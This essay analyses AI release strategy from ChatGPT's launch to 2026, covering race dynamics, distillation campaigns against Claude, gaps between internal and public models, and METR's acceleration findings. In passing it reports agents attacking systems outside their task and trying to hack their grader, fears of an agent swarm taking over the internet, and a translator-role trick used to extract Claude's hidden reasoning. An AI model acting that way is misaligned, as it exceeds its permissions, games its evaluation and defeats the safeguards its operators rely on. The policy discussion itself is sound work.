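| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard | 10 weeks |
| 30 March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority orders OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocks access | 4 months |
| 28 April 2023 | OpenAI restores ChatGPT in Italy | 5 months |
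| 18 May 2023 | New York City's schools chancellor announces the end of the ban | 5½ months |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament votes for specific duties on the developers of foundation models | 6½ months |
| August 2023 | 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, up from 38% in December 2022 | 8 months |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on an AI Act with rules for general-purpose models | 12 months |

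The quickest public bodies used powers they already had. New York's schools control their own networks, so they could block ChatGPT without a new rule. Pupils could still use it on their phones or at home, so the block did little to protect homework. When the chancellor, David Banks, reversed it, he wrote that the initial caution had overlooked what the technology could do for pupils, and he promised teachers examples and guidance. The block had lasted four and a half months before the city judged it to be wrong, although it may have given staff some time to think.

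Italy's regulator acted under the EU's general data protection law, which had applied since 2018. It objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting people's data to train its models and did not check users' ages. It also cited a data leak earlier in March. OpenAI returned four weeks later with clearer notices, an age check and a form for people who did not want their data used in training. These changes were modest, but they show that a regulator with an existing law can win concessions from a developer within weeks of deciding to act. The changes also depended on OpenAI running the model on its own servers.

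The AI Act is more complicated than the table suggests, because the member states' governments had begun to discuss duties for general-purpose models before ChatGPT existed. Their joint position, adopted on 6 December 2022 from a text diplomats had settled in November, included a section on general-purpose AI. It would have left the Commission to decide later how the rules for high-risk systems should apply to general-purpose AI. The Parliament's version of June 2023 went much further, requiring developers of foundation models to assess and reduce risks, and those whose models generate text or images to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. ChatGPT probably made these duties more specific and more urgent.

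Most of the 14-point rise in American concern probably came from people who had never used ChatGPT. In July 2023, Pew found that only 18% of American adults had ever used it. Users alone could account for the rise only if nearly four in five of them had become concerned within eight months, which is very unlikely. Much of the worry must have come from news and conversation about AI. Sutskever may be right that people need to see AI to take it seriously, but many evidently saw it only through what others shared.

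### Whether the launch helped institutions to adapt

One reading of these events is that sudden exposure leaves institutions unprepared. Schools had no policy on AI-written homework in December 2022, and the largest district in the United States adopted one in a hurry and then dropped it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT just before the winter holidays without giving anyone notice, even its own directors. The product lead, Nick Turley, told The Verge that he would not have chosen that date if he had known how big ChatGPT would be. A few months' warning, with an account of what the model could do with typical homework, would have been little trouble for OpenAI and would have given schools a term to prepare.

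The other reading is that the release itself got schools, lawmakers and the public to pay attention. OpenAI had publicly warned about machine-written text when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. Researchers had published papers on the risks, and developers had been building products on GPT-3 since 2020. Few schools had changed an assignment as a result, and it seems unlikely that another warning in September 2022 would have had more effect. This is the stronger of the two arguments for schools and the general public. It is weaker for lawmakers, since European governments were already drafting rules for general-purpose models based on what specialists told them. Institutions that employ people to follow AI could learn from papers and developer access, but most institutions don't employ anyone to do this.

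The readings conflict less than they seem to, because they compare the launch with different alternatives. Institutions would probably have been better prepared if OpenAI had opened a chat page to everyone in 2021, with a weaker model. They would have been worse off if OpenAI had waited for GPT-4, as some of its staff wanted, because the public would then have got its first good chatbot and a model that passed the bar exam on the same day. Launching earlier split that change into two steps three and a half months apart, so although many people remember the launch as a shock, it was more gradual than waiting would have been.

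However, a chat page in 2021 probably would not have worked. OpenAI's demonstration at the Microsoft conference got no attention, and Galactica got plenty for three days and then disappeared. A weaker chatbot might have confirmed the view that chatbots were toys. If so, no schedule could have avoided both the surprise and the indifference, because a release too modest to alarm people may not prompt them to act.

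One case cannot settle this, and no similar country received the same models in smaller steps, or all at once with GPT-4, to serve as a comparison. GPT-4, Bing's chatbot, Bard and a widely reported open letter calling for a six-month pause in training stronger models all appeared between Pew's two surveys, so the 14-point change cannot be attributed to ChatGPT alone. People also discuss ChatGPT because it succeeded, so a fair test of whether releases prompt institutions to act would have to include releases that everybody ignored.

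The institutions that did react were dealing with a weak model. Fedus told The Verge that ChatGPT "couldn't even do arithmetic" when it came out, and the worst that most schools faced was a term of cheating on essays. OpenAI had wanted the public to encounter AI while the stakes were low, and that happened with ChatGPT. But the company had badly misjudged the audience, so the size of the shock was an accident, and the stakes were low more because the technology was limited in 2022 than because of the release plan.

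## Whether public releases speed up AI development

The release of ChatGPT gave schools, companies and governments practice with a weak model. It may also have sped up the development of stronger models, which would have left society less time to act on what it learned.

### The objection that chatbots burn time

Scott Alexander made this objection in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a reply on his blog Astral Codex Ten to OpenAI's February 2023 essay. He compared the essay to a hypothetical statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, but says it will keep pumping oil until then.

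OpenAI's defenders could answer that early chatbots hurt nobody, whereas all oil does some harm. Alexander replied that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", because the research behind them uses up some of the years left before AI becomes dangerous. In 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected superintelligence in about 2043. By the time he wrote, they expected it in 2031, which left researchers eight years instead of twenty to learn how to control it. He suspected the forecasters had overreacted, and OpenAI was only one of several companies behind any real change.

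Alexander also thought that OpenAI's own argument supported a slower pace, with each new model released only after people had fully adapted to the last one and researchers had learned all they could from it. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November, had helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was about to announce GPT-4. Alexander concluded that OpenAI was gradualist only in that it did not do lots of research in secret and then release everything at once.

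Full adaptation is too strict a test, since some institutions were still catching up with ChatGPT nearly four years after its launch. Even without that test, releases can be both small and far apart only if development slows down, so the gradualist argument supports slower development, not just frequent releases.

How much this matters depends on how much a release shortens the time left to prepare. Suppose that society prepares at a steady rate, and that a public release makes each remaining year more productive but leaves fewer years. If the release cuts twenty years to eight, as in the Metaculus forecasts, each remaining year has to be at least two and a half times as productive to make up for the loss. If it cuts twenty years by four months, an improvement of less than 2% is enough. Two people who agree about what society learned from ChatGPT can therefore still disagree about whether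 OpenAI should have launched it, because they disagree about how much time the launch took away.

### Starting early to keep progress slow

OpenAI had already given an answer in its essay, writing that many people at the company thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and for progress from there to be slow. One reason was that AGI arriving sooner would leave less of a "compute overhang", which is spare computing power that a new AI method could use immediately.

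If everyone stopped AI research for ten years while the price of computing power halved every two years, the same budget would buy 32 times as much computing power, and the first laboratory to resume could move through several generations of models very quickly. If laboratories instead use the best hardware they can afford all along, they have to wait for new chips and data centres before each large advance. Alexander, who tried to set out the strongest form of this argument before rejecting it, added that a company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs a while to gather $1 billion, and that other people are likely to notice.

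The argument assumes that computing power grows at the same pace whatever AI companies release, but even before chatbots its growth depended on developers' spending. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), some of the company's future founders noticed in the mid-2010s that the computation used for the largest models was growing tenfold a year, doubling in one-seventh the time of Moore's law, the long-run trend in chips. Cheaper chips could not account for that growth, so most of it must have come from developers buying or renting more hardware.

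AI companies spent far more after ChatGPT's release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. He expected models trained in 2024 to cost about $1 billion, and the trend pointed to $10 billion for the generation after that. Together, these two tenfold increases would raise training costs a hundredfold, about three times the overhang in the ten-year example.

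OpenAI has also worked to expand the supply of computing hardware, whose scarcity it once hoped would slow progress. In early 2024, the press reported that Altman wanted to raise as much as $7 trillion to make more AI chips, and in 2025 the company secured deals for computing power worth up to $1.5 trillion. Rapid construction of data centres removes the prospect of slow progress that made the reply attractive, even if, as defenders can argue, every chip is in use and no hidden reserve builds up. A larger stock of hardware also makes a sudden advance in methods more dangerous, because the discoverer can run the new method on all of it.

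Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. OpenAI had hoped for an early start and slow progress, but so far only the early start has happened. Nobody can observe how fast progress would have been after a late start, and it might have been even faster. Still, the prediction that starting early would keep the pace manageable has held up poorly.

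### Saving a lead for later

Alexander reconstructed two further arguments for developing AI quickly. The first is that careful developers have a lead of perhaps two years over careless ones. They can use up this lead only once, by slowing down, and a year of studying dangerous models teaches more than a year of studying weak ones, so they should race now and slow down near the end. The second is that AI will eventually do something frightening but survivable, after which governments will act. It would be better for such an incident to happen five years before the real danger than five months before, and faster progress now might lengthen that interval.

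He doubted both. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had matched OpenAI's language models within months, so no company seemed able to keep a lead. The alignment researchers he spoke to already had plenty to study. The racing companies would also have to start acting responsibly just when their lead was most valuable.

Amodei now agrees with the first argument about the value of time. He writes that calls to slow down in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models, and he compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, but companies may not have a long enough lead to take that time. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage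 by Amodei reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which a lead of that size cannot provide without an agreement with China.

Something like Alexander's fire alarm happened in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. Amodei cites this as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He fears that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, the warning came much closer to five months than five years before the danger.

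### What rivals did after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's launch comes close to isolating the effect of a public release, because similar models had already been available through OpenAI's API for most of a year without causing a race. After ChatGPT let anyone use such a model for free, Google created a "green lane" to speed up internal reviews of AI products, and it announced Bard within ten weeks of the launch.

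This shows that a release can make rivals launch sooner and check less, which is different from making them invent sooner. Bard ran on LaMDA, which Google had built long before. ChatGPT's release affected development later, by attracting investment. Perrigo describes a frenzy of investment after ChatGPT, and Anthropic grew from about 50 employees in 2022 to around 500 in 2024, by which time it had raised more than $7 billion. Some of that money would have arrived anyway as models improved. Sutskever's company raised $3 billion with no product, so investors will fund development without a release, though apparently not on the scale that ChatGPT's success made possible.

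OpenAI tried to estimate such effects before it released GPT-4. It defined "acceleration risk" as the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner, and cited this risk as one reason it spent six months on safety work before the launch. It also asked forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions how changes to the timing, publicity and sale of GPT-4 would affect measurable signs of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months or announcing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 would reduce acceleration.

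OpenAI published these conclusions on the day it launched GPT-4, so it did not delay the launch by the extra six months. It gave no figures, so readers cannot tell whether the forecasters expected a delay to slow the field by days or by months. OpenAI called the forecasting method experimental, and nobody can now check what a September launch would have done.

The company also warned, from experience, that quiet publicity achieves little when a release makes a new ability easy to use. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched as a modest demonstration, is an example. A separate analysis found that GPT-4's main international effect would probably be to increase demand for competing products in other countries. A release can therefore encourage rivals even where people cannot use the model.

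### What Anthropic gained by waiting

Anthropic made the opposite choice in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and, by its own account, decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and possibly more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months after that decision. Anthropic began to release Claude when, as Anthropic put it, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

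In a podcast interview reported by NDTV in 2026, Amodei said that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting to release Claude. The dates suggest that a few months is an upper limit. Waiting could delay the race only until another company started it, and releasing Claude in the summer of 2022 might not have started it anyway. ChatGPT's success owed a lot to its free and simple web page, which a startup of 50 people might not have offered or been able to keep running.

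Secrecy may not have prevented all of the competitive pressure either, because a private model can still encourage a race if rivals suspect it exists. Amodei said that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful the models were, and some OpenAI staff wanted to launch ChatGPT quickly because they feared a competitor would launch first.

The value of the extra months is also uncertain. Amodei now says that more time in 2023 would have helped little with alignment research, and the models of 2022 were weaker still. The public could not use the time to prepare for a chatbot it had never seen. Amodei told Perrigo that waiting was probably right but "not totally clear-cut", and compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each pursue their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In such a situation, a company gains little by holding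 back unless the others do too.

Anthropic soon caught up, and its Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the best public model at the time. The company argues that a leader can pull others towards safer practices, but Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### Training rivals on a released model

Competitors can also learn directly from a public model through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can do this without the stronger model's weights by sending it millions of requests, recording the answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones.

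In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September, it had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. It attributed 151 million of them, all between May and July, to Alibaba (Сизов, *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, 2026). The copiers most wanted the model's step-by-step reasoning, which Anthropic normally shows only in summary. One of them obtained it by telling Claude to act as a translator and translate its working memory into Japanese.

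The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say it significantly shortens development. For example, they report that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3.

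The volume of copying is better established than its effect. The agencies do not estimate how many months copying saves. Their account also contains at least one error or confusion, since it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and has campaigned for tighter policy on chips, so it has reasons to stress the threat. Even so, companies would be unlikely to put this much effort into collecting data that did not help them.

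Distillation mainly helps followers catch up, because a model trained to imitate another has no obvious way to get far ahead of it. It can still speed up the leaders by shortening their lead and making them feel unable to pause. Distilled models may also lack the original's safeguards, which adds to the risk of misuse.

Developers may be able to limit this drawback without giving up public release. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. If Chinese models now fall further behind while their developers' supply of chips stays much the same, that will be evidence that distillation was an important reason they had kept up.

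### Telling the two causes apart

A company that withholds a model stops some kinds of acceleration and not others:

| What speeds development up | Does withholding the model stop it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals hurry their own launches | Mostly, unless they hear about the model | Google's response to ChatGPT |
| A popular product attracts investment | Partly | Anthropic's growth after ChatGPT; Sutskever's company raised money without a product |
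| Rivals train on the model's outputs | Yes, unless someone steals access | Anthropic's records of distillation |
| Rivals use the model to write their own software | Yes | MiniMax's use of Claude Code |
| The developer buys more computing power | Only if it loses the money to do so | Tenfold annual growth in the mid-2010s |
| The developer uses the model in its own research | No | Amodei's account of 2026 |

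In the fourth row, the security agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its internal software. AI that helps build AI normally gives an advantage only to the company that owns it, but a public release gives some of that advantage to everyone else.

Researchers can separate the effect of releasing a model from the effect of its existence by comparing the date it finishes training with the date outsiders first use it. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, but competitors began to rush only after ChatGPT was released in November, so the release contributed more to that rush than the existence of a stronger model did. Development can also speed up without public releases, since computing power grew during the mid-2010s, before any chatbot was good enough to sell.

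It is harder to tell what caused the speed-up of 2026. Amodei attributes it primarily to AI doing AI research, which a company can continue in private, but income from earlier releases helped pay for the computers that research runs on. A better test would track the leader and its followers separately after the leader withholds its best model. If release is the main cause, the followers should slow down first, and the leader should slow down later as its income falls behind its costs. If internal development is the main cause, the leader should keep accelerating, and the gap between its private models and other companies' models should grow.

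## How unreleased progress turns into a sudden public jump

A company that withholds its best model but keeps using it for research accumulates progress that outsiders do not see. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability, at a given time, between the best model a company uses internally and the best it offers the public. Whether this gap ends in a sudden jump depends more on how the gap changes over time than on its size.

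### Gaps, lags and steps

The gap depends on how fast AI improves and on the release lag, the time from a model's first internal use to its public release:

gap ≈ rate of progress × release lag

The recent trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index is 14 points a year. At that rate, a four-month lag leaves the best public model about 4.7 points behind the company's internal models on the day of its release. At double the rate, the gap is about 9.3 points. The gap then widens until the next release because the internal models keep improving.

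If progress is steady, a constant lag delays what the public sees but doesn't make each release a bigger jump. If a company releases a model every three months and holds each one for four months first, each release still gives the public three months of progress, or 3.5 points, the same as with no lag.

The steps change size only if the releases come further apart, the lag changes or progress itself speeds up:

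step = rate of progress × (time since the last release − increase in the lag)

A growing lag between development and release makes each public step smaller, but the next step is much larger if the lag then shrinks. Suppose a company's models improve by 14 points a year, and it adds a month to its lag at each of four quarterly releases, then returns to the original lag at the fifth. The public sees four steps of 2.3 points and then one of 8.2. The total is the same as for five equal steps, but almost half of it comes in the fifth release.

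| Releases and lag | Rate of progress (points a year) | Steps the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months, constant lag | 14 | 3.5 each time |
| Every three months, lag grows by a month four times, then returns to its original length | 14 | 2.3 four times, then 8.2 |
| Every three months, constant lag | 28 | 7 each time |
| No release for nine months, then one with the original lag | 14 | 10.5 |
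| No release for nine months, then one with the original lag | 28 | 21 |

The halt triples the usual step and the faster progress doubles it, so the 21-point step is six times the usual size. It is also about twice the distance between OpenAI's models o1-mini and o3. If harm rises with the square of the step, as in the earlier illustration, one step of 21 does three times as much harm as three steps of 7. But this assumes that society fully absorbs each smaller step within three months. Schools, publishers and legislators have taken far longer than that to adapt since 2022, so the advantage of smaller steps would be less than threefold.

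### False calm

While a lag is growing, public models make progress look slower than it is. Suppose that progress inside a company doubles to 28 points a year, but the company lengthens its lag by a month and a half at every quarterly release. Each release still brings 3.5 points, so anyone who follows only public models will conclude that nothing has changed. After a year, the gap between internal and public models has grown by 14 points. If the company then returns to its original lag, the next release is a jump of 21 points, as large as the one after a nine-month halt in releases. People would notice a halt, though, because customers expect new models and ask where they are.

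A constant lag can also hide an acceleration, though only for as long as the lag lasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) gives a possible example from Anthropic. Someone who looked only at the company's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz thinks this argument fails once the scores of internal models are included. Because the internal models are more recent, they would show any new acceleration first even if Anthropic's lag were constant.

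Claude Mythos also shows a limit of the arithmetic, which assumes smooth progress inside the company. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic made as much progress in two months as would normally take half a year or more. If a single new model accounts for that much progress, the public sees a large jump even if the company releases the model immediately. The company could make the jump smaller only by releasing weaker versions first.

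### METR's findings at Anthropic

The best evidence on the rate of progress inside a company comes from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

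METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

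That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would mean the acceleration is smaller than it looks, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or nearer 3. If the earlier rate was 14 points a year, a four-month lag would produce a gap of about 6 points at 1.3 and 14 points at 3.

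METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident the cause is not faster growth in training compute. This supports the view that the 2026 speed-up comes largely from work a company can do in private.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, estimates how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting. Her estimate starts from the fact that AI improves through both better methods and more computing power. For example, if each had contributed half of the earlier progress and computing power kept growing at its old pace, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress.

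Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, labour alone must increase 3² = 9 times to triple the rate of discovery. Cotra allows for the easiest discoveries running out and arrives at roughly ten times, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models. Such self-reports are weak evidence, and Cotra's estimate depends on METR's, so it is at least as uncertain. But if either is roughly right, people inside the company are already working in a way that nobody outside has had a chance to get used to.

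Outsiders cannot check most of the case. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published scores. That may be true, but METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

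### How far behind the public has been

METR's chart dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could first use it. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* uses these dates to compare Anthropic's best internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 allowing for a period when Anthropic had rolled back its public model Fable. A small group of researchers may well have used each model before most of their colleagues, so the full gap was probably somewhat larger.

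Brinton's points are on AECI, whose scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Both indexes use item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability, so they can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. Most of these benchmarks are internal, and few results link them to Epoch's public data.

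*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, charts Anthropic's progress and includes three unreleased models, dated August, September and November (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). According to Seth Lifland's LessWrong post *Shortform* (2026), one internal model scores 186.3 on AECI, 6.9 points above the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 179.4. But a reader who replied to the post said that Fable 5.2 scores 173 on Epoch's own index. Subtracting that figure from 186.3 would give a gap of more than 13 points, almost half of it due to the mismatch between the two scales.

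Brinton avoids this mistake by taking both scores from the same index. His 5 points could still be larger or smaller than 5 points on Epoch's index. The reader estimates that AECI has recently grown by about 2 points a month, or 24 a year, 1.7 times Epoch's trend of 14. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up by about the same factor, so a point probably means roughly the same on both scales. But the reader also found that Anthropic had given the closely related model Mythos 5.2 a score of 177.1 in an earlier document, so Anthropic's own figures may shift by a couple of points.

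At 2 points a month, Brinton's average gap is two and a half months of progress and the newest gap is about three and a half. This difference is not good evidence that the gap is growing, because the gap always widens between releases and Fable 5.2 had been public for about a month when Kaplan's charts appeared. Brinton's figure is an average over many release cycles.

### Whether lags are getting longer

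The record does not show a trend towards longer lags in calendar time. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training. In January 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. The model's first version had come out seven months before his remark and its second three months before, so the lag was between two and nine months. By 2026, Anthropic's public models were about two to three months behind its internal ones, according to the reader who replied to Seth Lifland.

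The first two lags are measured from the end of training, and the last from when most staff could use the model, so some of the apparent shortening may not be real. But the record does not suggest that companies have been holding models back for increasingly long periods.

The capability gap can grow even while the lag shrinks. Before the first reasoning models, the index rose by about 6 points a year, so GPT-4's seven-month lag amounted to a gap of 3.5 points. At 24 points a year, a lag of two and a half months amounts to 5 points. Unless companies shorten their lags as fast as progress speeds up, the public will fall further behind in capability, even if the wait for each model never gets longer.

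A single figure for a whole company can also hide a large gap in one field. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 but held back for months a different model that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Acharya and Delaney use this example in *The Hidden AI Frontier* to argue that companies increasingly keep their most advanced systems to themselves. One case does not establish a trend, but it shows that a company can release models on schedule and still have a much stronger unreleased model in a particular subject.

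*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who described unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones. The known gap of 6.9 points on Anthropic's index equals about half a year of progress at the old rate, which is substantial but may sound less dramatic than their description. Both can be true if the lead is greatest in a few areas. One may be mathematics, where Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

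### Reasons to hold back and reasons to release

Lags have not lengthened yet, but Patel expects them to, because releasing the best model will take more of a company's resources and benefit it less. Before a release, the company has to build filters against misuse, design the product, secure it on its partners' servers, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model for tasks such as making animated videos and slide presentations, which it hardly needs for its own research. This work takes people and computing power away from building the next model.

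Patel's second reason is public hostility. He thinks AI is only a year or two from doing some office jobs from start to finish. If each release then threatened another group of workers, companies might fear a backlash from the public or the government and find it safer to keep improving their models in private.

Meanwhile, the company's own use of its models would become more valuable. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. The firm estimates that Anthropic now accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments or the company's own use of Claude. Patel concludes that these companies are in the business of self-improvement and serve customers only incidentally.

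The rise in internal use is more informative than the 70% figure, which has no earlier number to compare it with. Both are an investor's estimates. If they are correct, customers still account for two-thirds of Claude's use.

Customers also pay for much of the computing power that research needs. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. A company that stopped releasing models would put that growth at risk and might soon be unable to afford the research it was trying to protect. Investors could replace the lost revenue for a while. They have funded Sutskever's company this way, but on a much smaller scale so far. Several employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profits before safety,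 which suggests that people inside the companies still feel strong pressure to release models.

A company that keeps its progress secret may still face hostility. METR's findings about internal models have already led Mowshowitz to support a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. People who discover that a company has been hiding a much stronger model may be angrier than if they had seen it released in stages.

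For now, competition is probably the stronger force, and the short lags of 2026 fit this. But to compete, a company only has to offer something better than its rivals do. A company with a large private lead can satisfy its customers with a model slightly better than the best alternative and keep its stronger models private. The public would see frequent small improvements and be falsely reassured while the gap between released and unreleased models grew.

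Rivals also limit how far the public can fall behind the leading company. If the nearest rival is four months behind the leader and releases its models after three months, the public is never more than about seven months behind the leader's internal model. At 28 points a year, that gap is about 16 points. The limit disappears if the leader pulls away or if its rivals also withhold their best models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only, according to Mills. If they did, the eventual jump might come from a third developer that caught up and published its model's weights. Neither company would have chosen the timing, and the release could not be undone.

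### Where the adaptation argument breaks

A growing gap between unreleased and public models first makes people's beliefs about AI less accurate. They judge AI by the models they can use, so they underestimate what it can already do. If the delay before release is also growing, they underestimate how fast AI is improving too.

Specialists can also find out late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later.

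Whether the delay leaves institutions less time to respond depends on whether the harm comes from public or internal use. Students cannot cheat with a model before its release, so a university's time to react still starts then. A longer delay could even help the university if someone told it what was coming. Harm from internal use starts before the release. Mills attributes the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, to unreleased models, which Hugging Face could not have tried out in order to prepare.

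Developers still get some feedback when they keep a model internal, as OpenAI did before it paused one in July 2026. But a few thousand employees, most of them using the model for technical work, will miss problems that appear among hundreds of millions of people. For example, they could not easily have discovered how many users were confiding in ChatGPT about their mental health. Lawmakers get even less feedback, because nobody outside the company is using the model and complaining about it.

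Other parts of the argument for gradual release seem to hold while the gap between unreleased and public models is growing. The public steps are small, early harms stay limited, and defences against the last public model still work against the next one. All three conditions fail together when the gap closes. A supervised exam would still work after a step of 21 points, but a fraud filter that a bank had tuned to last year's models might stop working the day the new one came out. The bank would have had no intermediate model to reveal the problem earlier.

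## Giving defenders access first: Claude Mythos and the withheld models of 2026

A developer can give selected defenders access to a dangerous capability before releasing it to everyone else. For example, a bank whose fraud filter fails on the day of a large release would be safer if its security staff had used the new model before criminals could. The delay is meant to limit misuse, such as someone outside the company using the model to break into computers or make a weapon. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Mythos in 2026. By the end of November it had gone further and paused the general release of new frontier models.

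### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, offered a theory of such delays in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a response to a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. That paper proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner agrees that such people will try to use AI for very destructive attacks and that society is not ready, but she thinks no government can keep a given capability from them for long.

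Toner's reason is that although the best model costs more to train each year, matching any fixed level of performance soon becomes much cheaper. A model that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A government can watch the few companies at the frontier, but to stop everyone else from running a model that helps a novice hack a power grid, it would have to watch more and smaller computers every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion because of the traces in the soil. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues that real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were somewhat enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

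Toner would rather make good use of the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Against cyberattacks, they could teach the operators of critical infrastructure what to expect, build the newest models' abilities into defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop vaccines and drugs that work on many pathogens, stockpile protective equipment, and get better at detecting outbreaks. Most of these measures require a reliable forecast of what the model will make possible, but few require anyone to use it, so giving defenders early access is only one way to use a buffer.

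A buffer gets longer if the capability spreads later or if defenders learn about it sooner. Toner therefore supports modest delays, such as keeping the weights of frontier models private. She also values experiments that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. OpenAI had written that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for this capability had already begun.

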